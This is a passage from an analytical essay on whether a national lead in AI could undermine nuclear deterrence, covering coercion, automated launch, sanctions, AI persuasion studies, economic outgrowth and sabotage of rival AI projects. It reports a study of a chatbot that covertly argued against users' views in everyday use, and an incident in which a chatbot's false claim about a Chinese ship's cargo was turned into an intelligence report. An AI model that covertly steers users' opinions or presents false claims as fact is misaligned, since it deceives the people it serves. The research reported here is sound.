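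A leading state with a temporary or secret advantage might prefer to use it without warning. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some players had a secret way to hack their rival's nuclear command. Many of them used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had it also launched a nuclear attack. The players were officers, officials and academics, and no lives were at stake, but the result suggests that some people would treat such an advantage as a reason to strike.

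### Would the demands ever stop?

A threat works only if obeying it keeps the target safe. Hitler called the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe. Czechoslovakia gave it up in October 1938, along with most of its border fortifications, and was almost defenceless when Germany took Prague less than six months later.

A regime that handed over warheads would face the same danger, because each concession would make the next one harder to refuse. Suppose the regime rates the harm of giving up half its warheads at 5, losing power at 100, and war at 200. If it trusted the leading state to stop there, it would accept a risk of war of up to 2.5 per cent to keep those warheads. If it thought that giving them up would lead to its fall half the time, the average harm of giving way would rise to about 52, and it would accept a risk of up to about 26 per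 cent.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that powerful states often fail at coercion because the stronger they are, the more easily they could come back with another demand, which gives the target more reason to resist the first one. A growing AI lead would make this problem worse, because the leading state's promises to demand nothing further would become less reliable even as its threats became more frightening.

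Recent events give regimes little reason to trust that concessions will protect them. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. While the bombing was still going on, North Korea's foreign ministry said publicly that disarming had left Libya open to attack. Iran signed its memorandum with the United States in June 2026, and by September the United States was again threatening to bomb an Iranian nuclear site.

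The leading state could offer the regime's leaders a safe place to live abroad, or ask another power to guarantee the agreement. China might act as guarantor for North Korea, if North Korea trusted it. Letting the regime keep a submarine or a few well-hidden launchers would be a more convincing guarantee, because the regime could still resist further demands. But the leading state would then have won a concession without disarming the regime.

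### Demands too small to fight over

The leading state could instead make a series of demands, each too small for the rival to start a nuclear war over. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the United States might use AI to build up overwhelming conventional forces near Taiwan while persuading China's elite that a war there would be unwinnable. The leading state could also use hard-to-trace sabotage to slow the rival's economy and military research, so that its own lead kept growing.

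Suppose the leading state wants something worth 100 to the regime and takes it in 100 equal pieces. The regime would accept a 50 per cent risk of war to keep the whole, but if it considered each piece separately, it would accept only a 0.5 per cent risk to keep that piece. A regime that saw it was losing the whole might therefore fight over a piece worth very little in itself.

The leading state would not know which piece that was. If each of the 100 steps carried a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of completing them all without a war would be only 37 per cent. A leading state willing to accept a 5 per cent risk at each step could still find every step worthwhile. Stopping after ten steps would keep the total risk below 10 per cent but leave the regime with most of what it had.

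According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the point at which a leader would fight depends on domestic politics, fear for the regime's survival and personal pride. A leader might tolerate great losses and then react violently to an insult. That point can also shift, because a leader who has given way several times may feel unable to do so again.

The war in Ukraine showed how uncertain such judgements are. The United States and its allies supplied Ukraine with artillery, then tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, and Russia did not carry out its nuclear threats. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 in fairly good order, so nobody found out whether the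 estimate was right.

AI might help the leading state predict a rival's reactions by analysing leaders' speeches, intercepted conversations and past decisions. It would have few examples to learn from, because no leader has ever started a nuclear war in response to gradual pressure. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also considers using AI to manipulate the leaders directly, but predicts that leaders with their own trusted AI advisers could resist. A regime that relied on a foreign model for that advice would have less protection.

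### Letting a computer carry out the threat

A state can make a threat more believable by giving up the ability to back down. Schelling compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could do something similar by letting a computer launch its nuclear weapons if a rival crossed a stated line. The Soviet Perimeter system was designed for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a state could also use automation to protect an invasion.

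Researchers surveyed people in Britain to test how they respond to nuclear threats, including threats of an automatic launch by AI. Participants first read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions Putin kept control of the decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should join the strikes despite the threat.

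The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control, a threat of an automated nuclear response raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 11 to 20 per cent.

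The first survey's wording may have exaggerated the difference, because it stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey of about 1,060 people left out that statement. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the same scenario to 117 members of the British parliament. On average the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague warning and about 39 per cent after either explicit threat, so automation did not make the threat noticeably more believable. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer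 was in charge, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down.

The experiment is only modest evidence that automation helps a state make threats, because MPs answering a survey do not face the consequences of their choices, and few of them would make the decision in a real crisis. The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government might be unable to confirm this, since a computer looks much the same whether or not it will launch.

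Automating nuclear retaliation would add little to a lagging state's threat to respond to a nuclear attack, which is already believable. It could add more to threats over lesser matters, where a human leader would probably back down. In principle, automation could therefore help the state resist gradual pressure. But the computer would have to detect when the rival had crossed the line. Radar can detect a missile or an aircraft, but untraceable sabotage or a slow military build-up produces no clear signal to trigger a response.

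Automated launch would also be most dangerous for the states with the strongest reason to want it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A lagging state with poor sensors would remove the person who could make that judgement. It would also entrust its survival to software when its rival's AI was much better at finding software flaws. The leading state might be able to disable the system secretly, but a mistake in the attempt might trigger a launch.

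## Do nuclear weapons protect a regime from sanctions, subversion and propaganda?

Nuclear weapons have done little to stop rivals from imposing sanctions on a regime, broadcasting to its people or funding its opponents. Such pressure has rarely changed a nuclear-armed regime's most important policies, but the governments of the Soviet Union and South Africa both fell after years of it. A leading state could use AI to apply much more of this pressure without giving its rival a believable reason to use nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether the extra pressure would achieve much.

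### What can a nuclear threat deter?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that nuclear weapons limit the pressure states can put on each other but do not end it. The limit depends on how much harm the pressure does. In Powell's model of brinkmanship, a regime that rates the harm from sanctions at 4 and from nuclear war at 200 would accept at most a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war to have the sanctions lifted. Firing a nuclear weapon at another nuclear power would make such a war almost certain, so few governments would believe a threat to do so over sanctions.

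Sanctions are also hard to answer with a single strike, because dozens of governments and thousands of companies take part and the damage builds up over months. A radio broadcast or a payment to an opposition newspaper does even less immediate harm, and the regime may not be able to prove who paid.

Noor (2023) argues in *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine* that deterrence works only within a certain range, and that a threat beyond it may look implausible. She is writing about weapons for use against invading troops, but the point applies even more strongly to economic disputes.

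### States that have tried it

Pakistan has come closest to threatening nuclear retaliation for economic pressure. According to *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Tasleem, 2016), its nuclear weapons are mainly meant to deter conventional and nuclear attack by India. But in 2002 the general in charge of nuclear planning, Khalid Kidwai, described four situations that could lead Pakistan to use them. The first two were losing much of its territory and losing much of its armed forces. The third was "economic strangling", and the examples given were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus, according to the Indian news site The Wire. The fourth, as listed by the commentary site Stratheia, was Indian action to destabilise Pakistan politically or create large-scale internal subversion.

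India tested the third of these lines in April 2025. After gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, it announced it was suspending the treaty that divides the Indus waters. Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war and respond with the "complete spectrum of National Power". India sent formal notice of the suspension the same day.

Pakistan's threat did not save the treaty, but it may still deter India from cutting off the water. India had not yet done so, because its dams on the rivers that supply Pakistan could hold back only a small part of the flow.

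The fourth line looks weaker. Pakistan has long accused India of supporting insurgents in its Balochistan province, which India denies. If Pakistan is right, India has been crossing this line for years without nuclear retaliation. Sood writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that nuclear signalling between the two countries often consists of "rhetorical noise" and does not depend on raising alert levels.

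Russia linked its nuclear forces to sanctions more vaguely. On 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, President Putin ordered them onto special alert. Interfax's *Putin orders putting deterrence forces on special alert* (2022) reports that he blamed aggressive statements by NATO leaders and complained about Western economic measures. Western governments had just agreed to cut some Russian banks off from the SWIFT payments system and freeze Putin's personal assets, according to DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022). The next day the United States and the European Union blocked transactions with Russia's central bank, leaving it unable to use roughly $300 billion of its reserves. A week later Putin said the sanctions were like a declaration of war, but he did not respond to them as an act of war.

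In December 2017, North Korea called a new round of United Nations sanctions an act of war. Within months it was preparing for a summit with the United States.

### What the pressure changed

The table separates the pressure outside powers applied from what happened afterwards. The pressure did not necessarily cause the changes in the last two columns.

| Regime | Outside pressure | Policy afterwards | Rulers afterwards |
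|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea since 2006 | UN sanctions, covering most exports by 2017 | Talks in 2018–19, but a growing arsenal | The Kim family kept power |
| Russia since 2022 | Frozen reserves; trade and banking sanctions | Still fighting in Ukraine three years later | Putin won another term in 2024 |
| India and Pakistan after 1998 | American and other sanctions | Both kept their weapons | The army seized power in Pakistan in 1999 |
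| Soviet Union in the 1980s | Broadcasts, aid to opponents, limits on technology exports | Sweeping reforms | The state dissolved in 1991 |
| South Africa until the early 1990s | Arms embargo, trade and financial sanctions | Gave up six nuclear bombs and apartheid | The government lost power in the 1994 election |

Sanctions hurt North Korea's economy, which shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018, according to estimates by South Korea's central bank. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted the most harmful sanctions. President Trump wanted more, and the talks failed. The pressure therefore led Kim to make an offer but did not make him disarm.

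China also did a great deal to protect North Korea. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that China has influence over North Korea through coal and food imports. China has never fully used that influence, partly because it fears a collapse on its border. The case therefore shows that a regime can survive pressure that its most important trading partner does not fully support, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if China joined in fully.

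In the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments imposed very severe sanctions but refused to enforce a no-fly zone, largely because that could have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. Russia's nuclear weapons probably helped to prevent the no-fly zone, but they did not prevent the sanctions. The sanctions did less harm than many economists had expected. Russia's economy shrank by less than 2 per cent in 2022 and grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years, helped by military spending and by oil sales to China and India.

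The sanctions that followed the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 are weaker evidence, because neither country could hit the United States with a nuclear missile. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told the United Nations that the tests were meant to prevent "the threat or use of force" against his country. The tests did not prevent his own army from overthrowing him 17 months later, after a dispute over a failed military operation in Kashmir. The United States had eased many of the sanctions by then, and it lifted most of the rest in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

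American political warfare against the Soviet Union went much further. In a 1983 directive, President Reagan made it American policy to encourage a more pluralistic Soviet system. The United States broadcast to Soviet citizens, secretly funded the Polish trade union Solidarity and armed rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, but it responded to the broadcasts by jamming them and arresting dissidents.

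Scholars disagree about how much the American campaign contributed to the Soviet collapse. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the collapse partly to the cost of the arms race. But Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein pointed out in *Reagan and the Russians* (1994) that, by the CIA's revised estimates, Soviet military spending stayed roughly constant through the 1980s. Low oil prices, nationalist movements and Mikhail Gorbachev's own reforms also weakened the state.

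South Africa's government kept its nuclear bombs secret, so they could hardly have deterred sanctions, and they were of no use against a long revolt by its own population. After years of sanctions and revolt, the government gave up the bombs while negotiating an end to white rule.

### Can AI persuade a hostile public?

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in a short conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

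Two of their other results suggest that a large lead in AI would bring a much smaller lead in persuasion. They estimate that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would be only about 3 points more persuasive. Special training raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, so a lagging state could build persuasive chatbots of its own. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point.

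AI is now better at persuasion than very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from producing more information more quickly. A leading state could run millions of such conversations at once, if it could find people willing to have them.

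Getting people to act is a different task from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could do it with 14,779 British adults. Talking to a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. That could help a foreign power if many citizens secretly disliked their government. But the British participants could sign in a minute without any danger, whereas someone who joined a protest in North Korea could be killed.

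A foreign government would also have to overcome suspicion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot but gave them different information about it. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people given no information, and by about the same among those who saw a label identifying it as an AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points among people who were told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and were shown its instructions. A regime could warn its citizens in the same way, and they might be warier of an enemy state than of a British campaign.

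Hiding the purpose of AI persuasion can make it much less effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 Americans were given a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On one yes-or-no measure, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21.

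The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. Four in ten of its targets never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economics. Velez and colleagues estimate that its arguments moved the people who received them by only 0.068 standard deviations, far less than the open conversation did. People whose everyday questions gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others, perhaps because a brief aside is much weaker than a whole conversation. Some users also noticed the bias, and the group as a whole became less willing to keep using the chatbot.

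Censorship would reduce the effect further. Suppose a foreign chatbot reached 10 per cent of a population despite the censors, and its users knew where it came from. If it moved their opinions by 6.3 points and 40 per cent of that shift remained after a month, the average opinion in the country would then have shifted by about 0.25 points. Repeated conversations might achieve more, but users would have to keep coming back despite the risk of arrest.

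A foreign power might do better to focus on the few people who could remove the leader. None of these experiments comes close to testing that. The participants were ordinary volunteers discussing matters such as domestic policy, whereas a general considering a coup must consider guards, rivals and his family's safety. He also needs to know that others will join him. If plotters must approach ten officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. If AI helped them choose officers half as likely to report them, that chance would fall to 22 per cent. Good intelligence about the elite may therefore be more useful to a foreign power than a persuasive chatbot.

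### Censorship and surveillance

The regime can use the same technology at home, with advantages that no foreign power has. In the experiments, researchers found large effects when they paid people to have a persuasive conversation. A foreign state cannot make a rival's citizens take part, but a dictatorship could require such conversations in schools, workplaces and the army.

A regime can also control which chatbots people use. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how authoritarian information control reappears in the restrictions built into language models. A citizen who asks such a model about a banned subject may get a refusal or the official account. If the regime also blocks foreign models, the citizen has few ways to check the answer.

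AI could also make surveillance much cheaper. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Software could monitor a whole population's phone calls and messages with far fewer people, which would make the regime less dependent on officers who might change sides.

East Germany still collapsed, because its leaders lost Soviet support and did not order their troops to fire on huge crowds. Surveillance identifies a government's opponents but does not make the government willing to shoot them. Surveillance also creates records that an enemy can steal, as Israel did when it tracked Iran's leaders through Iranian street cameras and hacked communications.

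### Could a leading state outgrow its rivals?

A leading state might gain more by leaving a regime alone and becoming vastly richer. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether AI could let one country come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He illustrates this with the formula:

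Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. This example uses invented starting figures. The leading country starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 6 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows at 4 per cent.

| Year | Leading country's output | Rest of the world's output | Leading country's share |
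|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16½ | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the gap opens in the last two years. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so growth would have to run into physical limits before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

The leading country also has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade with one another and form the larger economy. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter cannot grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be 73 per cent. The United States and its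 allies together already have more than half.

No country can yet make everything it needs, so one that cut off trade might have to rebuild whole industries, such as the one that makes machines for producing advanced chips. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept that loss, or separate from the others gradually, because rapid growth would soon make up for it.

Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously as an objection. Copying something is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. Companies would want to sell their AI abroad, and buyers could take robots apart to see how they work. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so much of the new machinery would probably be built there too. He concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop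 this spread. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would fall sharply once AI had replaced the human staff who know the secrets. Replacing staff would protect research better than products on sale, which buyers could still take apart.

Davidson thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, by extending their controls on exports of AI chips to authoritarian countries. China could supply Russia or North Korea instead, as it already does with many other goods. A lagging state is therefore in the greatest economic danger if every country with advanced AI refuses to share it.

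The leading country could also claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by being first to capture much of the rest. A nuclear threat to prevent this would be hard to believe, because putting solar panels in space takes away nothing the regime already has.

### Poor but armed

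North Korea is the best evidence that a nuclear-armed regime can survive even when a rival's economy far outgrows its own. The American economy is already almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and the United States has neither disarmed the regime nor removed it. If the gap grew to 100,000 times, North Korea would still have its warheads and the same reasons to use them if someone invaded.

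But a much richer rival could afford defences that cost too much today. At current prices, the 100,000 orbiting interceptors in Pimpale's scenario would cost $2.2 trillion, or about 7 per cent of annual American output. In the last row of the table, the leading country's output has grown a hundredfold, so the same shield would take less than 0.1 per cent of it. Economic growth could therefore bring back the threat of a disarming strike, unless the lagging state could keep adding missiles.

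The historical record can also be read as evidence that nuclear weapons don't protect a regime from sanctions, subversion and propaganda. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's political system ended while it still had them, and South Africa's ended soon after it gave them up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the same could happen to a Russia without advanced AI once its oil and economy no longer gave it influence abroad.

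Relative decline is most dangerous to a regime when its elite can see it and cares. Soviet officials could compare their country with the West, and many of them came to want what the West had. North Korea's rulers have kept most of their people from making that comparison and have made the elite's safety depend on the Kim family. Pressure from a state far ahead in AI might therefore hasten change more in Russia, whose elite long travelled and kept money abroad, than in North Korea. If the regime could also replace workers and policemen with machines, it would have less to fear from discontent of any kind.

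Nuclear weapons also give outside powers a reason not to push a regime to collapse. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", although the break-up of the Soviet Union would remove America's main rival. His government worried about who would control the Soviet warheads, which were spread across several republics. A state far ahead in AI that could bring down a nuclear-armed regime might hold back for the same reason, at least until it had a plan to secure the weapons.

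## What can a lagging state do to keep its deterrent?

A lagging state can make its nuclear forces harder to defeat or try to shrink the AI lead that threatens them. Strengthening its forces mostly takes old technology, and a state that already has good warning systems can do some of it within weeks. It can reduce the lead by getting AI from someone else or sabotaging the leading state's projects. Several of these measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

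The costs and times in this table are rough judgements based on past programmes. Decoys, tunnels and better-trained crews protect individual launchers and are often cheaper than anything in the table.

| Response | Cost | Time needed | Does it need advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | Billions to hundreds of billions of dollars | 3–10 years | No |
| Launch on warning | Low for a state with warning satellites, billions for one without | Weeks, or 5–10 years | No |
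| Salted bombs | Probably modest for a state with hydrogen bombs | A few years | No |
| Buying, copying or stealing AI | Little for an open model, billions for chips | Days to years | No, but it needs chips |
| An ally's protection | Loss of independence | Months to years | Only the ally does |
| Sabotage | Millions for hacking, possibly a war for bombing | Months to years | Increasingly, as the leading state's defences improve |

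### Building more weapons

China has been expanding its arsenal faster than any other state. The Stockholm institute's estimate rose from 320 warheads in January 2020 to 620 in January 2026, an average of 50 a year. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year. It has built launchers even faster. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three new silo fields with roughly 320 silos in total, most of which China dug within about three years.

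Few states could afford this. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that replacing America's 400 silo missiles, along with their silos and command posts, would cost $141 billion. China presumably pays much less, but even a tenth of that would be about half of North Korea's annual economic output. North Korea may also have enough fissile material for only about 30 more warheads, and after that it could build them only as fast as its reactors and centrifuges produced more.

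Extra launchers help even against a very effective attack. In the earlier example of a 99 per cent effective strike backed by missile defences, going from 100 launchers to 400 raised the chance of at least one hit from 10 to 33 per cent. But the leading state can deploy more warheads too. The United States has about 1,900 in storage and could return some of them to its missiles long before China could build as many.

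### Launching sooner

Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles without new construction, because they launch before the attacker's warheads arrive, however accurate those warheads are. A state that has warning satellites and keeps warheads on its missiles could adopt it by changing orders and training crews. Pakistan and North Korea have no such satellites and would need years to build them, though an ally could share data from its own. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system.

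The danger is that leaders would have only minutes to tell an attack from a false alarm. The United States had a false alarm in 1979 and the Soviet Union had one in 1983, and there have been several others.

| Date | Cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | An American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon | Officers doubted the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York |
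| June 1980 | A faulty computer chip put hundreds of missiles on American displays | Bomber crews started their engines |
| January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine missile | Russian officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase |
| March 2022 | India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan | Pakistan tracked it and did not retaliate |

In each case officials had reason to doubt that an attack was coming. Leaders who expect an attack have less reason to dismiss an alarm. Suppose a warning system has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a convincing false alarm on a given day. If leaders think the chance of a real attack that day is one in a million, an alarm is about 1,000 times more likely to be false than true. If they fear a disarming strike and put the chance at one in 1,000, the same alarm is as likely to be true as false.

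A large AI lead would make false alarms more dangerous even if it didn't make them more common. Petrov dismissed the 1983 warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to be much larger. An officer who knew the other side had very accurate weapons and a missile shield might find a small attack more plausible.

Keeping weapons ready also causes accidents. American bombers on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, each carrying four hydrogen bombs. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, though there was no nuclear explosion. The United States stopped the flights after the second crash. Thieves or rebellious officers might also seize complete weapons sent out on mobile launchers.

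### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026), a commentary on the CNN report *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026). The report was about an incident that spring during the war with Iran.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and its answer wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The military launched aircraft and prepared to board the ship, but called off the operation after officials checked the underlying intelligence. CNN relied on four unnamed sources and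 could not find out what the cargo was. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which goes far beyond what CNN reported. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war", but nobody has reported a nuclear alert, and China might have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions. The incident is better evidence of how an AI error can spread. The false claim looked reliable once it was in the usual format. Officials caught it because they had time to go back to the original intelligence, but a commander deciding whether to launch on warning might not have that time.

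### Bombs that threaten everyone

A salted bomb is a nuclear weapon surrounded by a material that becomes intensely radioactive when the weapon explodes. The physicist Leo Szilard described one using cobalt in 1950 to warn people where the arms race might lead. Radioactive cobalt loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so contaminated land could stay dangerous for decades. No state is known to have built a salted bomb.

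A lagging state might want these bombs because the wind would carry their fallout to its enemies. A government could in theory explode enough of them on its own territory to poison those enemies, and missile shields would not protect them. But the fallout would reach its own people and neighbours first, including any allies nearby. The threat would be hard to believe unless the regime's survival was at stake, and even then officers might refuse to carry it out. The leading state would also have a strong reason to find and destroy the bombs early, and other countries might help it.

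Poseidon and smuggled warheads can also get around a missile shield, and they let the regime choose its target, so salted bombs make sense only for a regime that has lost every better option.

### Getting AI from someone else

Buying the best AI hardware has become harder. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including for chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind.

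Stealing a model is easier than stealing a chip industry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its first atomic bomb, which closely copied an American design that spies had supplied. But a stolen model stops improving on the day of the theft, while the leading state's laboratories keep improving theirs. The thief also needs chips to run the model and factories to build whatever it designs.

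A state might fall far behind in AI and still protect its deterrent, because a modest supply of chips may be enough for defence. Searching command software for flaws, testing camouflage and planning launcher movements take far less computing power than running a whole weapons industry.

A state could instead rely on an ally with advanced AI. North Korea has defence treaties with both China and Russia, and either could share warning data or repair North Korea's software. A promise to fight on its behalf would be less dependable. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France went on to build its own arsenal. Russia, if it relied on China, would be depending on a neighbour whose troops it fought in 1969.

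### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate them with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. A state starts a project to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others.
2. Its rivals find out through spies, hackers and satellites.
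3. They conclude that they are in danger either way. If the state controls the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone.
4. They try to stop the project, starting with hidden sabotage such as spoiling the AI's training. If that fails, they move on to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally to bombing data centres.
5. The state expects all this, so it does not start the project, or it agrees to limits.

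Unlike mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of making a rival's AI project fail, so the sabotage has to work. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a state could escape sabotage by putting its data centres in bunkers, because construction would take years and rivals would have a reason to attack before it finished. They propose inspections so that states can show one another that they are not seeking dominance.

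Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they might miss the important breakthrough or imagine one that had not happened. A better training method can fit in a few pages of code, which satellites cannot photograph. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubted that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could spread its work over many sites. If a project used five data centres and an attack on each had a 60 per cent chance of disabling it, the chance of disabling all five would be 8 per cent.

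Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line, and that states could treat fully automated AI research as the point at which to act. They also thought rivals could learn a lot by spying on AI companies, whose security is poor. These arguments answer the objection about knowing when to act better than the one about stopping the project. Even if China knew exactly when an American laboratory had automated its research, it might be able to delay the work by only a few months.

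Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but it would be an attack on American territory, and the attacker would rely on its nuclear weapons to discourage a heavy response. MAIM therefore cannot replace a nuclear deterrent, though it could give a state time to repair one. Sabotage would also become harder as the lead grew, because the leading state could use its better AI to find intruders.

### Sabotage as an equilibrium

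In Philip Root's model for RAND, which starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, each country does better by sabotaging the other. This table illustrates this with invented payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

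If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is the better choice either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

This version assumes two players who choose once, at the same time, and cannot make binding promises. It also assumes that sabotage benefits the saboteur. If the risk of war took 2 points off the saboteur's payoff for each act of sabotage, cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other side did. The conclusion depends more on the payoffs than on the mathematics, and nobody can measure the payoffs yet.

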